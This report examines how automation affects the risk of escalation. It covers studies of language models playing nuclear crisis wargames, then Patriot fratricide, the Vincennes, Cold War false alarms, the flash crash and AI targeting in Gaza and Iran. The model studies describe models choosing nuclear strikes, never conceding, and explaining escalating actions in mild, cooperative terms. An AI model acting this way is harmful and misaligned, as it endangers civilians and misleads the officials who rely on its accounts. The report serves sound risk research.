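*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a much more detailed game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

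On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital. The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level. A game in which a model played itself counts as two appearances.

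| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, a figure that made headlines. But the count includes every choice at or above a limited strike on his scale, and two of the higher options are only threats against cities, so some of those games may have involved no nuclear strike. A single such choice is also enough for a long game to count. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model chose a limited strike or anything higher in more than 11% of its moves.

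No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options. Nuclear moves rarely made the other side back down. By Payne's figures, they did so 14% to 25% of the time, depending on which moves he counts.

### What the deadlines changed

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in one of six appearances, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. The average severity of the other two models' actions barely changed.

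If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, chance would produce such a lopsided split only about once in 330 times. But the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, the model read that its enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the execution of the country's leaders. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. He reports that in early rounds, before he enforced deadlines, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that survival required a first strike. This suggests that the deadlines caused the difference, but he does not say how many such games he ran.

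An effect of deadlines would fit the theory of repeated games, since a rival cannot punish cheating after the last round. On the final turn of a contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 justified a limited nuclear strike by writing that "there is no future turn to recover", and it won. A real government that feared a first strike could reason the same way.

The effect of Payne's deadlines is different from that of machine speed, because the deadlines were numbers of turns and the models went through the same steps of reasoning on the last turn as on the first. The games therefore test how a player acts when few turns remain, but not how it acts when it has too little time to think.

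### Rules that pushed the models upwards

In Payne's game, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in severity was larger. A side that got far enough ahead won outright. Conceding therefore automatically lost territory, which makes it less surprising that no model tried it. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but victory depended on territory, however many civilians had died.

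When a model chose a nuclear option, even a warning, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would simulate an accident by replacing the choice with one up to three steps more severe. The rival saw the action but did not know it was an accident. The LessWrong post reports 46 accidents in the 21 games. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Both were attributed to GPT-5.2, which had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

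Including accidental escalation was reasonable because it is a real danger. But those two accidents ended their games at once, so nobody could see whether the other side would have accepted an explanation. A rule that let accidents go in both directions, or that continued the game afterwards, would have tested more.

### The same model in other experiments

Two studies from August 2026 gave GPT-5.2 simpler decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for one move at the end of a game against an opponent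 that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and the instructions did not mention civilians.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Limited nuclear strike or higher in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | Limited nuclear strike or higher in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
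| Touchent | Nuclear launch in 93% to 100% of runs |

The rows measure different things, since a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a whole game but only one in a single question. Still, a reader who saw only one of these studies could conclude that GPT-5.2 almost never uses nuclear weapons or almost always does, depending on the study.

Small changes of wording also had large effects within a single experiment, even when the military situation stayed the same. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a version of the scenario in which its side was already winning and had no need to launch. It launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the English text came with an instruction to reason in English, the rate was 93%, and with an instruction to reason in Japanese it was 37%. Five other models launched in most runs in either language, while Claude Opus 4.6, in English,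 launched only when its side was losing.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a similar effect in a simulated dispute over Greenland, where all eight models escalated more when the scenario was about coercion. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Including sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect of at most eight percentage points.

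The benchmark also included questions about whether a country should join agreements to limit nuclear weapons. GLM, a Chinese model, declined about 72% of the time and Gemini 69%, while GPT-5.2 cooperated in 56% of answers. The models could answer only yes or no, which limits how far their refusals can be compared with the resistance of real governments. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option to a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperation with conditions in all 14.

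Models can also describe their choices in milder terms than the choices warrant. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models four exercises that students at American universities had already played. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both models and students chose more severe actions as the exercises went on, yet the models' explanations mostly concerned cooperation and stability. An official who read only the explanations could miss that the actions had become more severe.

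### From simulated leaders to real ones

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both use wargames to study nuclear crises, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that wargames are a way to study human judgement, so a game between models is evidence only about models, not about war between people. They attribute the escalation to the models learning from books on nuclear strategy, which discuss threats and resolve at length and say little about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it.

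Nobody has tested this explanation. Models presumably trained on much the same books avoided nuclear use in more than 98% of the crisis answers that Jensen and colleagues collected, so the situation and the rules must matter too.

A model playing a president also has nothing to lose. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and that models may lack any equivalent. But he adds that human restraint may be weaker than it looks, since every nuclear crisis so far has ended without nuclear use and nobody knows what leaders would do under greater pressure.

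These simulations are weak evidence that an AI would start a nuclear war. The models were general-purpose products, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all prohibited military uses when Rivera and colleagues ran their games. An armed force would add its own instructions, documents and tools, and the resulting system might behave quite differently. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said that people will keep control over nuclear use.

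Simulations show that results from one AI model cannot be assumed to hold for another. In one benchmark's crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly, and the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23% across models. Payne's games suggest that a model's behaviour also depends on its opponent. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear warnings. When it played Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base in one side's homeland. One game of each kind is weak evidence, but the difference is consistent with the argument against testing automated forces only against themselves.

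Inconsistent advice may be the more immediate problem. Jensen and colleagues put each question to a model five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% the same model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked once would see a single confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might reverse it. The experiments on automation bias suggest that some officers would accept it. Jensen and colleagues did not test how people use such advice and leave that question to future research.

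## Accidents and near misses in automated systems

Players in a wargame know that nobody will die, but real crews have run automated defences and warning systems for decades, and investigators have reconstructed some of their worst mistakes almost minute by minute. Air-defence crews have mistakenly shot down aircraft. Officers watching for nuclear attack have received false warnings and recognised them as false, usually within minutes.

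### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them by type, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

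On the night of 22 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft should have answered the battery's electronic query with a coded reply, but no reply came. The battery crew had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). They fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another battery's software classified an American F/A-18 Hornet as a ballistic missile, and the battery crew shot it down, killing the pilot.

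US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and said the crew had followed its procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic identification system had performed "very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries also had weak links to other radars that could have corrected their errors. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software.

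The batteries wrongly shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties over 30 days, or about one in 20,000. They also engaged nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the 11 targets in the panel's account, nearly one in five, were friendly. If Iraq had launched 900 missiles and the error rate per sortie had been the same, about one target in 450 would have been friendly. The panel thought the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never made, and recommended giving operators more control. Commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

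Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that in a third incident, a Patriot radar wrongly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar in response. The Defense Science Board says the Americans who bombed the battery believed it was an enemy one. Of these cases, this comes closest to the chain reaction that theorists describe, although a pilot chose to bomb the radar. The exchange went no further, and because both crews served the same commanders, someone could find out what had happened by asking them.

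### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis air-defence system, the navy's most advanced, had accurate data on the aircraft. Its recordings, which navy investigators later examined, show the aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code.

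Sailors in the ship's control room nevertheless told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards them and gaining speed. One reported a code that Iranian military aircraft used. The investigators thought he had probably left the system listening for codes at Bandar Abbas airport, which fighters also used, after the airliner had flown on. The crew radioed several warnings and got no answer. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew of the Stark had reacted too slowly to an attack 14 months earlier.

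The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort what the instruments showed. The displays made this easier because the large screens showed an aircraft's position but not its altitude. To tell a climb from a descent, an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small screen. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had tracked the same aircraft and judged it harmless.

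Human control did not protect the flight, because the crew misread a system that was working. Better displays might have saved the aircraft. Automatic fire might also have spared it if the navy had written rules that excluded climbing aircraft with civilian codes, but nobody can know what rules it would have chosen for a ship in a gunfight.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

American early warning worked in stages. Satellites could detect the heat of a launch, and radars could detect the missiles some minutes later. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts, including one at the Pentagon and one at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. If anything looked suspicious, duty officers held a conference call, and if it still looked threatening, they held a second call with more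 senior people. A third type of call would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reports that in 1979 and the first half of 1980 officers held 3,703 routine first-stage calls, 147 more about possible threats to North America, and four second-stage calls. Two of the four second-stage calls involved real objects. In October 1979 a radar registered a spent rocket falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile, and in March 1980 one of four missiles that the Soviet Union fired in training seemed to be on an unusual course. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), an aide to the president's national security adviser wondered during the October alarm "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

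Computer faults caused the other two second-stage calls. The table compares them with the best-known Soviet false alarm.

| | What the displays showed | Time | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | A large Soviet attack | About six minutes until satellites failed to confirm it | Satellites and radars detected nothing; tension was low |
| 3 June 1980, United States | Two missiles, then 200, then different numbers at different posts | First all-clear after about three minutes; alert ended after 33 | Sensors detected nothing; the numbers made no sense |
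| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Five American missiles, one after another | 15 minutes of warning from radars, perhaps 30 with satellites | Too few missiles; new satellites; radars detected nothing |

In November 1979, software for testing NORAD's computers fed data simulating a Soviet attack into the live warning displays. The simulated attack looked plausible, so officers needed other sensors to rule out a real one. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, an account that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. Hartinger (1980), a letter from NORAD's commander to the head of the air force, reports that months of tests failed to reproduce the fault. The cause could have been human error, computer error or both.

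According to a former official's memoir, National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was told by telephone that 250 missiles were coming, and then that the number was 2,200. He was a minute from calling President Carter when a third call informed him that other systems showed no launches. He believed that Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The National Security Archive dates this episode to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), an article by the head of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980.

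Soviet leaders protested to Carter about the November alarm. Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether a false American alert could set off a "chain reaction" if Soviet warning officers saw it. An unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

A 46-cent chip caused the false alarm of June 1980. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with twos at random. NORAD's staff had no display of what the other posts were receiving. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of attack, and about two minutes after the first false reading he ordered crews to start their engines.

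Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, is less convinced in a 2023 post on his site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. NORAD gave an all-clear at 2:28 a.m., but officers at the Pentagon still convened the first call at 2:39 and the second at 2:49, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off at 2:51. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again.

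Nobody was close to launching a missile, but officers kept working through checklists after sensors had shown them that there was no attack. Podvig adds that if the false warning had come from a sophisticated AI assessment instead of a row of strange numbers, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the software produced the warning.

### What Petrov prevented

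The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 began with a satellite watching an American missile base in Montana. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite, the base and the sun had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The software classified the glare as a missile launch, then classified reflections from other clouds as four more. The Soviet Union had put the satellites into service in late 1982 before they were fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

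Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. That was a good reason to doubt this alarm, but it would not have helped with the simulated attack of 1979, which looked like an all-out strike. The same reasoning could also mislead an officer if a real war began with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, which Soviet planners feared. Ground radars were the more dependable check, as they would have detected real missiles some minutes later.

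In Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig doubts the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The software sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more levels would have assessed it. The Soviet Union also planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory, so the General Staff could at most have issued a preliminary command that prepared its forces to receive a launch order. If Podvig is right, the policy of waiting for explosions protected against false alarms more reliably than any one officer could. Podvig still thinks Petrov showed courage, because the satellites' designers took pride in leaving the assessment to computers and Petrov didn't know what would happen if he confirmed the alarm.

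### Perimeter and the Dead Hand

If a state waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates, the first ones may kill the people who would give the order. The Soviet Union addressed this risk partly with Perimeter, which many writers call the Dead Hand. Podvig's *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) distinguishes the Dead Hand, the general procedure for retaliating after the leadership is gone, from Perimeter, one of several ways to transmit the order.

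Perimeter's launch procedure starts when early warning detects an attack and Soviet leaders issue a preliminary command. Reserve command posts then wait for a launch order. If the posts lose contact with the leadership and sensors confirm nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, a post can give the order itself. Perimeter's rockets then broadcast the order, and the surviving silo missiles launch without any action by their crews.

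Experts dispute whether the last steps in Perimeter need a person. In 2006 Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'", according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026). Designers had considered launching the rockets unless someone sent a signal to stop, but dropped the idea because they feared nobody could halt the process. Podvig is less categorical in his 2026 post. He writes that the wider system could in principle have run automatically in the 1980s, and quotes a retired general, Victor Khalin, who says an upgraded command post in the Urals can now work in automatic mode. A Soviet document shows that the system did not run automatically at the time, and contains a proposal to switch to automatic mode only in a crisis.

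A second dispute is about whether Russia has revived the Dead Hand. In September 2026 the Sunday Times and two partner organisations reported, from procurement records and satellite images, that it had done so by expanding that command post. Podvig accepts that Russia enlarged the site, but says nobody had ever switched the system off.

He also thinks the argument over automatic mode matters less than it seems, because an officer under orders to turn a key when a red light comes on does little that a wire could not. He worries more about the earlier steps, in which computers assess the warning and leaders issue the preliminary command. Soviet forces once received a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. This is some evidence that officers will question an order, but it also shows that a mistaken command can raise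 the readiness of missile forces.

### Five seconds that stopped a market

Financial markets have much more experience than armies of automated systems reacting to each other. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 American share prices were already falling over the Greek debt crisis. According to the joint report of the two American market regulators, the crash then went as follows:

1. At 2:32 a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9% of the market's recent trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours.
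2. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. At 2:41 they began to sell, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes.
3. Those firms' programs then traded the same contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts and together ended up with only about 200 more than before. The higher volume made the fund's program sell faster.
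4. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover when trading resumed.

Investigators still disagree about what caused the 2010 Flash Crash. Regulators emphasised a mutual fund's automated selling program, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders he meant to cancel. None of these explanations depends on a malfunction. Every program did what its owner had written it to do, and inadvertent escalation works in the same way.

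Altmann and Sauer point out that nobody can halt rival states as an exchange halts its traders, but the markets were also fragmented during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's pause covered only one futures contract. Shares traded on many exchanges with different rules, and some kept collapsing after the futures had steadied. Some trades went through at prices as low as one cent or as high as $100,000. Regulators later imposed common pauses on individual shares across all the exchanges.

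Traders had also accepted the pause in advance as a condition of using the exchange, and it took effect automatically. Rival armies could in theory program their weapons to stop for a few seconds after a certain number of shots, but a commander whose drones stopped could not know whether the enemy's had stopped too, and might lose them all. A trader whose program stops knows that the other programs have stopped as well, and at worst loses some money. States can call each other on a hotline, but a call takes far longer than the five seconds that were enough in Chicago.

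After the 2010 Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but a missile strike cannot be undone. Falling prices also attracted buyers looking for bargains, which helped end the crash, whereas the loss of ships and aircraft does not attract anyone who would gain by reversing it.

Armies do have an advantage over trading firms, though, because a weapon that shuts down stops adding to the fighting. Some trading firms shut their programs down during the crash, which made it worse because fewer buyers remained. If both sides' weapons stop when they meet something unfamiliar, fighting will tend to die out, although an enemy who knows this could deliberately confuse the other side's weapons.

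The price war over the textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, was slow enough for a customer to work out the rules. In April 2011 Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, found that one seller slightly undercut the other each day by setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's. The second seller set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if anyone ordered from it. Together, the two rules raised both prices by about 27% a day. At that rate a book takes about seven weeks to go from $135 to the peak of $23.7 million.

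Neither pricing rule was foolish on its own. The spiral ended without outside intervention when one seller cut its price to about $106 and the other's program promptly followed it down to about $135. So one side can end a spiral by itself if it loses little by backing down. The seller gave up only a price that nobody would have paid, but a commander who stops firing first may lose a fleet.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

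In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. Such systems are complex, so faults in separate parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last and leaves little time to notice a fault and stop it. Researchers at Berkeley answered with the idea of high-reliability organisations. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power operator, which did dangerous work every day with very few accidents. The researchers credited constant training, backups, and a culture in which junior staff report mistakes and can halt an operation.

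The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against American nuclear history in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and his conclusion was closer to Perrow's. He argued that the false alarms resulted from deeper faults in the command system, and that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting those faults.

The June 1980 fault fits Perrow's theory well, since it arose in a message meant to check that the lines worked. John Borrie, in a chapter of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), argues more generally that backups add complexity, which can itself cause failures. But backups also caught the error, and they help most when they share nothing with the system they check. In this case, the satellites and the newest submarine-watching radars sent their data to the other posts by routes separate from NORAD's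 faulty message.

The military's record of learning from accidents and near misses is mixed. NORAD built a separate site for testing software after November 1979, and GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* predicted that changes to the test message would prevent another alarm like the one in June 1980. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's reports with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The Berkeley researchers praise such habits. However, the Patriot's identification system failed repeatedly in exercises and still had not been repaired when it was used in war.

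Machine speed favours Perrow's side of the argument because it makes a system more tightly coupled. High-reliability organisations depend on people who notice something odd and have time to act, as when a carrier's deck crew waves off a landing. Nobody can intervene like this when two swarms are exchanging fire every two seconds, so the safeguards would have to be in the software before the fight.

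A carrier's crew also gets daily practice at launching and landing aircraft, and soon finds out if it has made a mistake. NORAD's officers, by contrast, had plenty of practice in dismissing false signals, with more than 200 calls a month, but none in recognising a real attack. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained in 1979 of a "complacency" about false alerts. Dismissing alerts out of habit can be as dangerous as the automation bias found in experiments.

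### Counting errors without a count of the rest

None of these errors led to war between major powers. How reassuring that is depends on how many errors there were, which nobody knows. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false signals from its own computers, and its spokesmen guessed at two or three a year. Soviet records are mostly closed. Outsiders learn about alarms that leaked or were later declassified, and in almost all of these an officer caught the mistake. The known cases involving weapons are instead skewed toward mistakes that nobody caught in time, because a shootdown prompts an inquiry, while an operator who holds fire on a misidentified aircraft may leave no trace.

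Even a complete count would be weak evidence that the risk of war is low. If each of the 147 calls about possible threats to North America had a 2% chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through all of them without a war would be about 5%. The record therefore makes a risk much above 2% per call unlikely, but at nearly 100 calls a year, a 2% risk would still mean about two wars a year. The four second-stage calls are even weaker evidence, since four peaceful outcomes in a row would happen one time in 16 even if each call had an even chance of ending in war.

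Nobody believes the risk was nearly that high, but the reason is what we know about the safeguards, not the tally. The calculation also treats all alarms alike, although most of these came in calm periods. Sagan argues that officers might have launched bombers or done something worse if a false alarm had come during a serious political crisis or coincided with Soviet missile tests. Petrov's alarm came at a tense time, which makes it the most informative of the three, though Podvig's account suggests that Soviet procedure left it little chance of causing a war.

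The record also includes no case of two hostile automated forces facing each other at close range, so even a better count of accidents and near misses would not make it possible to estimate how often the flash wars that theorists fear would occur. In the nuclear alarms, people had minutes to respond, and the other side's forces were doing nothing unusual. In the Patriot shootdowns, the crews had seconds, but the pilots they fired on were allies who did not shoot back.

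## Autonomy in wars and armed incidents since 2019

The war in Ukraine is closer to a clash between two automated forces than the Patriot shootdowns or the nuclear false alarms were, because Russia and Ukraine both have drones that can steer themselves into a target. In Gaza and Iran, only one side had software that helped its officers pick targets faster than people could alone. The question in all three wars is whether speed and autonomy made the fighting spread or leaders chose to widen it.

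### The last 500 metres in Ukraine

Drones now take part in more than 90% of Ukraine's confirmed strikes, according to defence ministry figures cited by the Slovenian news site 24ur in *Fedorov* (2026). Pilots usually steer small attack drones using live video from the drone's camera. The video often fails in the last seconds because both armies jam the radio link, and hills and buildings block it as the drone descends. With automatic guidance, the pilot marks a target before the video fails, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software compares the camera's images with images loaded beforehand and adjusts the engines, but does not understand the situation as an operator would.

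Jamming drives this kind of autonomy more than speed does. At 60 miles an hour a drone takes about 19 seconds to cover 500 metres, long enough for a pilot to call off an attack if the link still works. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin glass-fibre control cable, which jammers cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it keeps the pilot in control to the end.

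In September 2026 Ukraine tested automatic guidance from seven companies. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts. That standard is modest, because if every company's drone had only a two-in-three chance of hitting on each attempt, six or more of the seven would still pass about 40% of the time.

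Combat is harder because the enemy hides. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, says in Air Force Times that automatic targeting can capture "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS was more favourable in 2025, reporting that automatic guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The two figures may measure different things. If software can lock on to 45% of targets and hits 75% of those, about a third of attempts succeed, which is still better than 10–20%.

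The ministry also says AI-guided hits have increased tenfold since the start of 2026. It gave no starting number, so the share of strikes that use such guidance could still be small.

In most of these attacks a person still chooses the target. A drone that only follows a vehicle its pilot has marked would seem to fall outside the CCW experts' wording of September 2026. Other drones come closer to the definition. An expert interviewed by UNN said an operator can guide a drone to an area, and the drone can then search for a target by itself even if the link fails. He thinks operators will remain necessary, because a drone that flew 200 kilometres alone could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or its own side. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could find and select targets without an operator.

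Interceptor drones, which ram or explode beside other drones, are the clearest case of machines fighting machines. They defend Ukrainian cities against the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* describes how an operator locks on to the Shahed and the interceptor then flies to it alone. This helps in bad weather and under jamming. Such an interception is more like a ship's gun stopping a missile than a flash war, because the Shahed does not fire back and losing one does not prompt Russia to launch more.

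Ground robots are further behind. The ministry counted more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, mostly to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded. The armed ones are largely remote-controlled. A photograph caption in Mukhina's *War's next tech leap* (2026) describes a machine gun on a robot whose operator aims it with a tablet, sometimes from a dugout hundreds of metres away. In December 2026 a Ukrainian brigade and the manufacturer Tencore reported testing AI navigation on a ground robot during a combat mission. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) calls the test the world's first.

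Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, wants to go much further. In September 2026, two months after President Zelensky dismissed him, he launched the "Army of Robots", a private venture that plans to invest in companies and run its own projects. Antena 3's *Ucraina pregătește „armata roboților”* reports that it aims to have a humanoid robot kill an enemy soldier within six months and to take a Russian position without infantry within a year. Ukrainian units have already attacked positions with ground robots alone, but they do not count a position as taken until soldiers stand on it.

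This autonomy did not start the war or spread it to another country. Russia's government chose to invade in 2022, when few drones had such guidance. Software has made individual attacks more likely to succeed, and may have made the fighting deadlier, but governments decided to attack power stations, strike deep inside Russia and bring in North Korean troops.

### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Israel's army used software in Gaza to suggest what and whom to attack. One system, the Gospel, recommended buildings. Another, Lavender, scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, according to an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. Six intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer reported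 spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

At 20 seconds a name, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours. The army still had a person approve each name, but left that person little time to find the one in ten that was wrong.

The army disputes this account. It said it had no system that predicts whether someone is a terrorist, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to check each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the records are secret.

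Software affected the scale of the bombing. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that the army had produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza in earlier years, while a new system had produced 100 in a day during the 2021 fighting. An air force that runs out of targets has to slow down or stop, and software can remove that limit. But people set the rules, and Abraham's sources said commanders had allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant. Hamas had no automated force that could react to Israel's, so the war in Gaza did not test the chain reaction between machines. The later fighting with Hezbollah, the Houthis and Iran resulted from decisions by those groups and by governments.

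### A school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. That day two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation.

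The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that this tool was not connected to the official target database, a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. The database continued to list the site as military.

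Staff then fed the site into the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps officers plan strikes. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut the time staff spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Confidence that the site was military stayed high through the human reviews that followed, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. The military had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

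The evidence does not show that an AI system decided to attack a school, how much Maven's ranking contributed to the choice, or whether Central Command carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind the target. The officials could not say whether a civilian-harm review would have caught the error. The investigators' report was still unpublished in October 2026, when The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to delay it.

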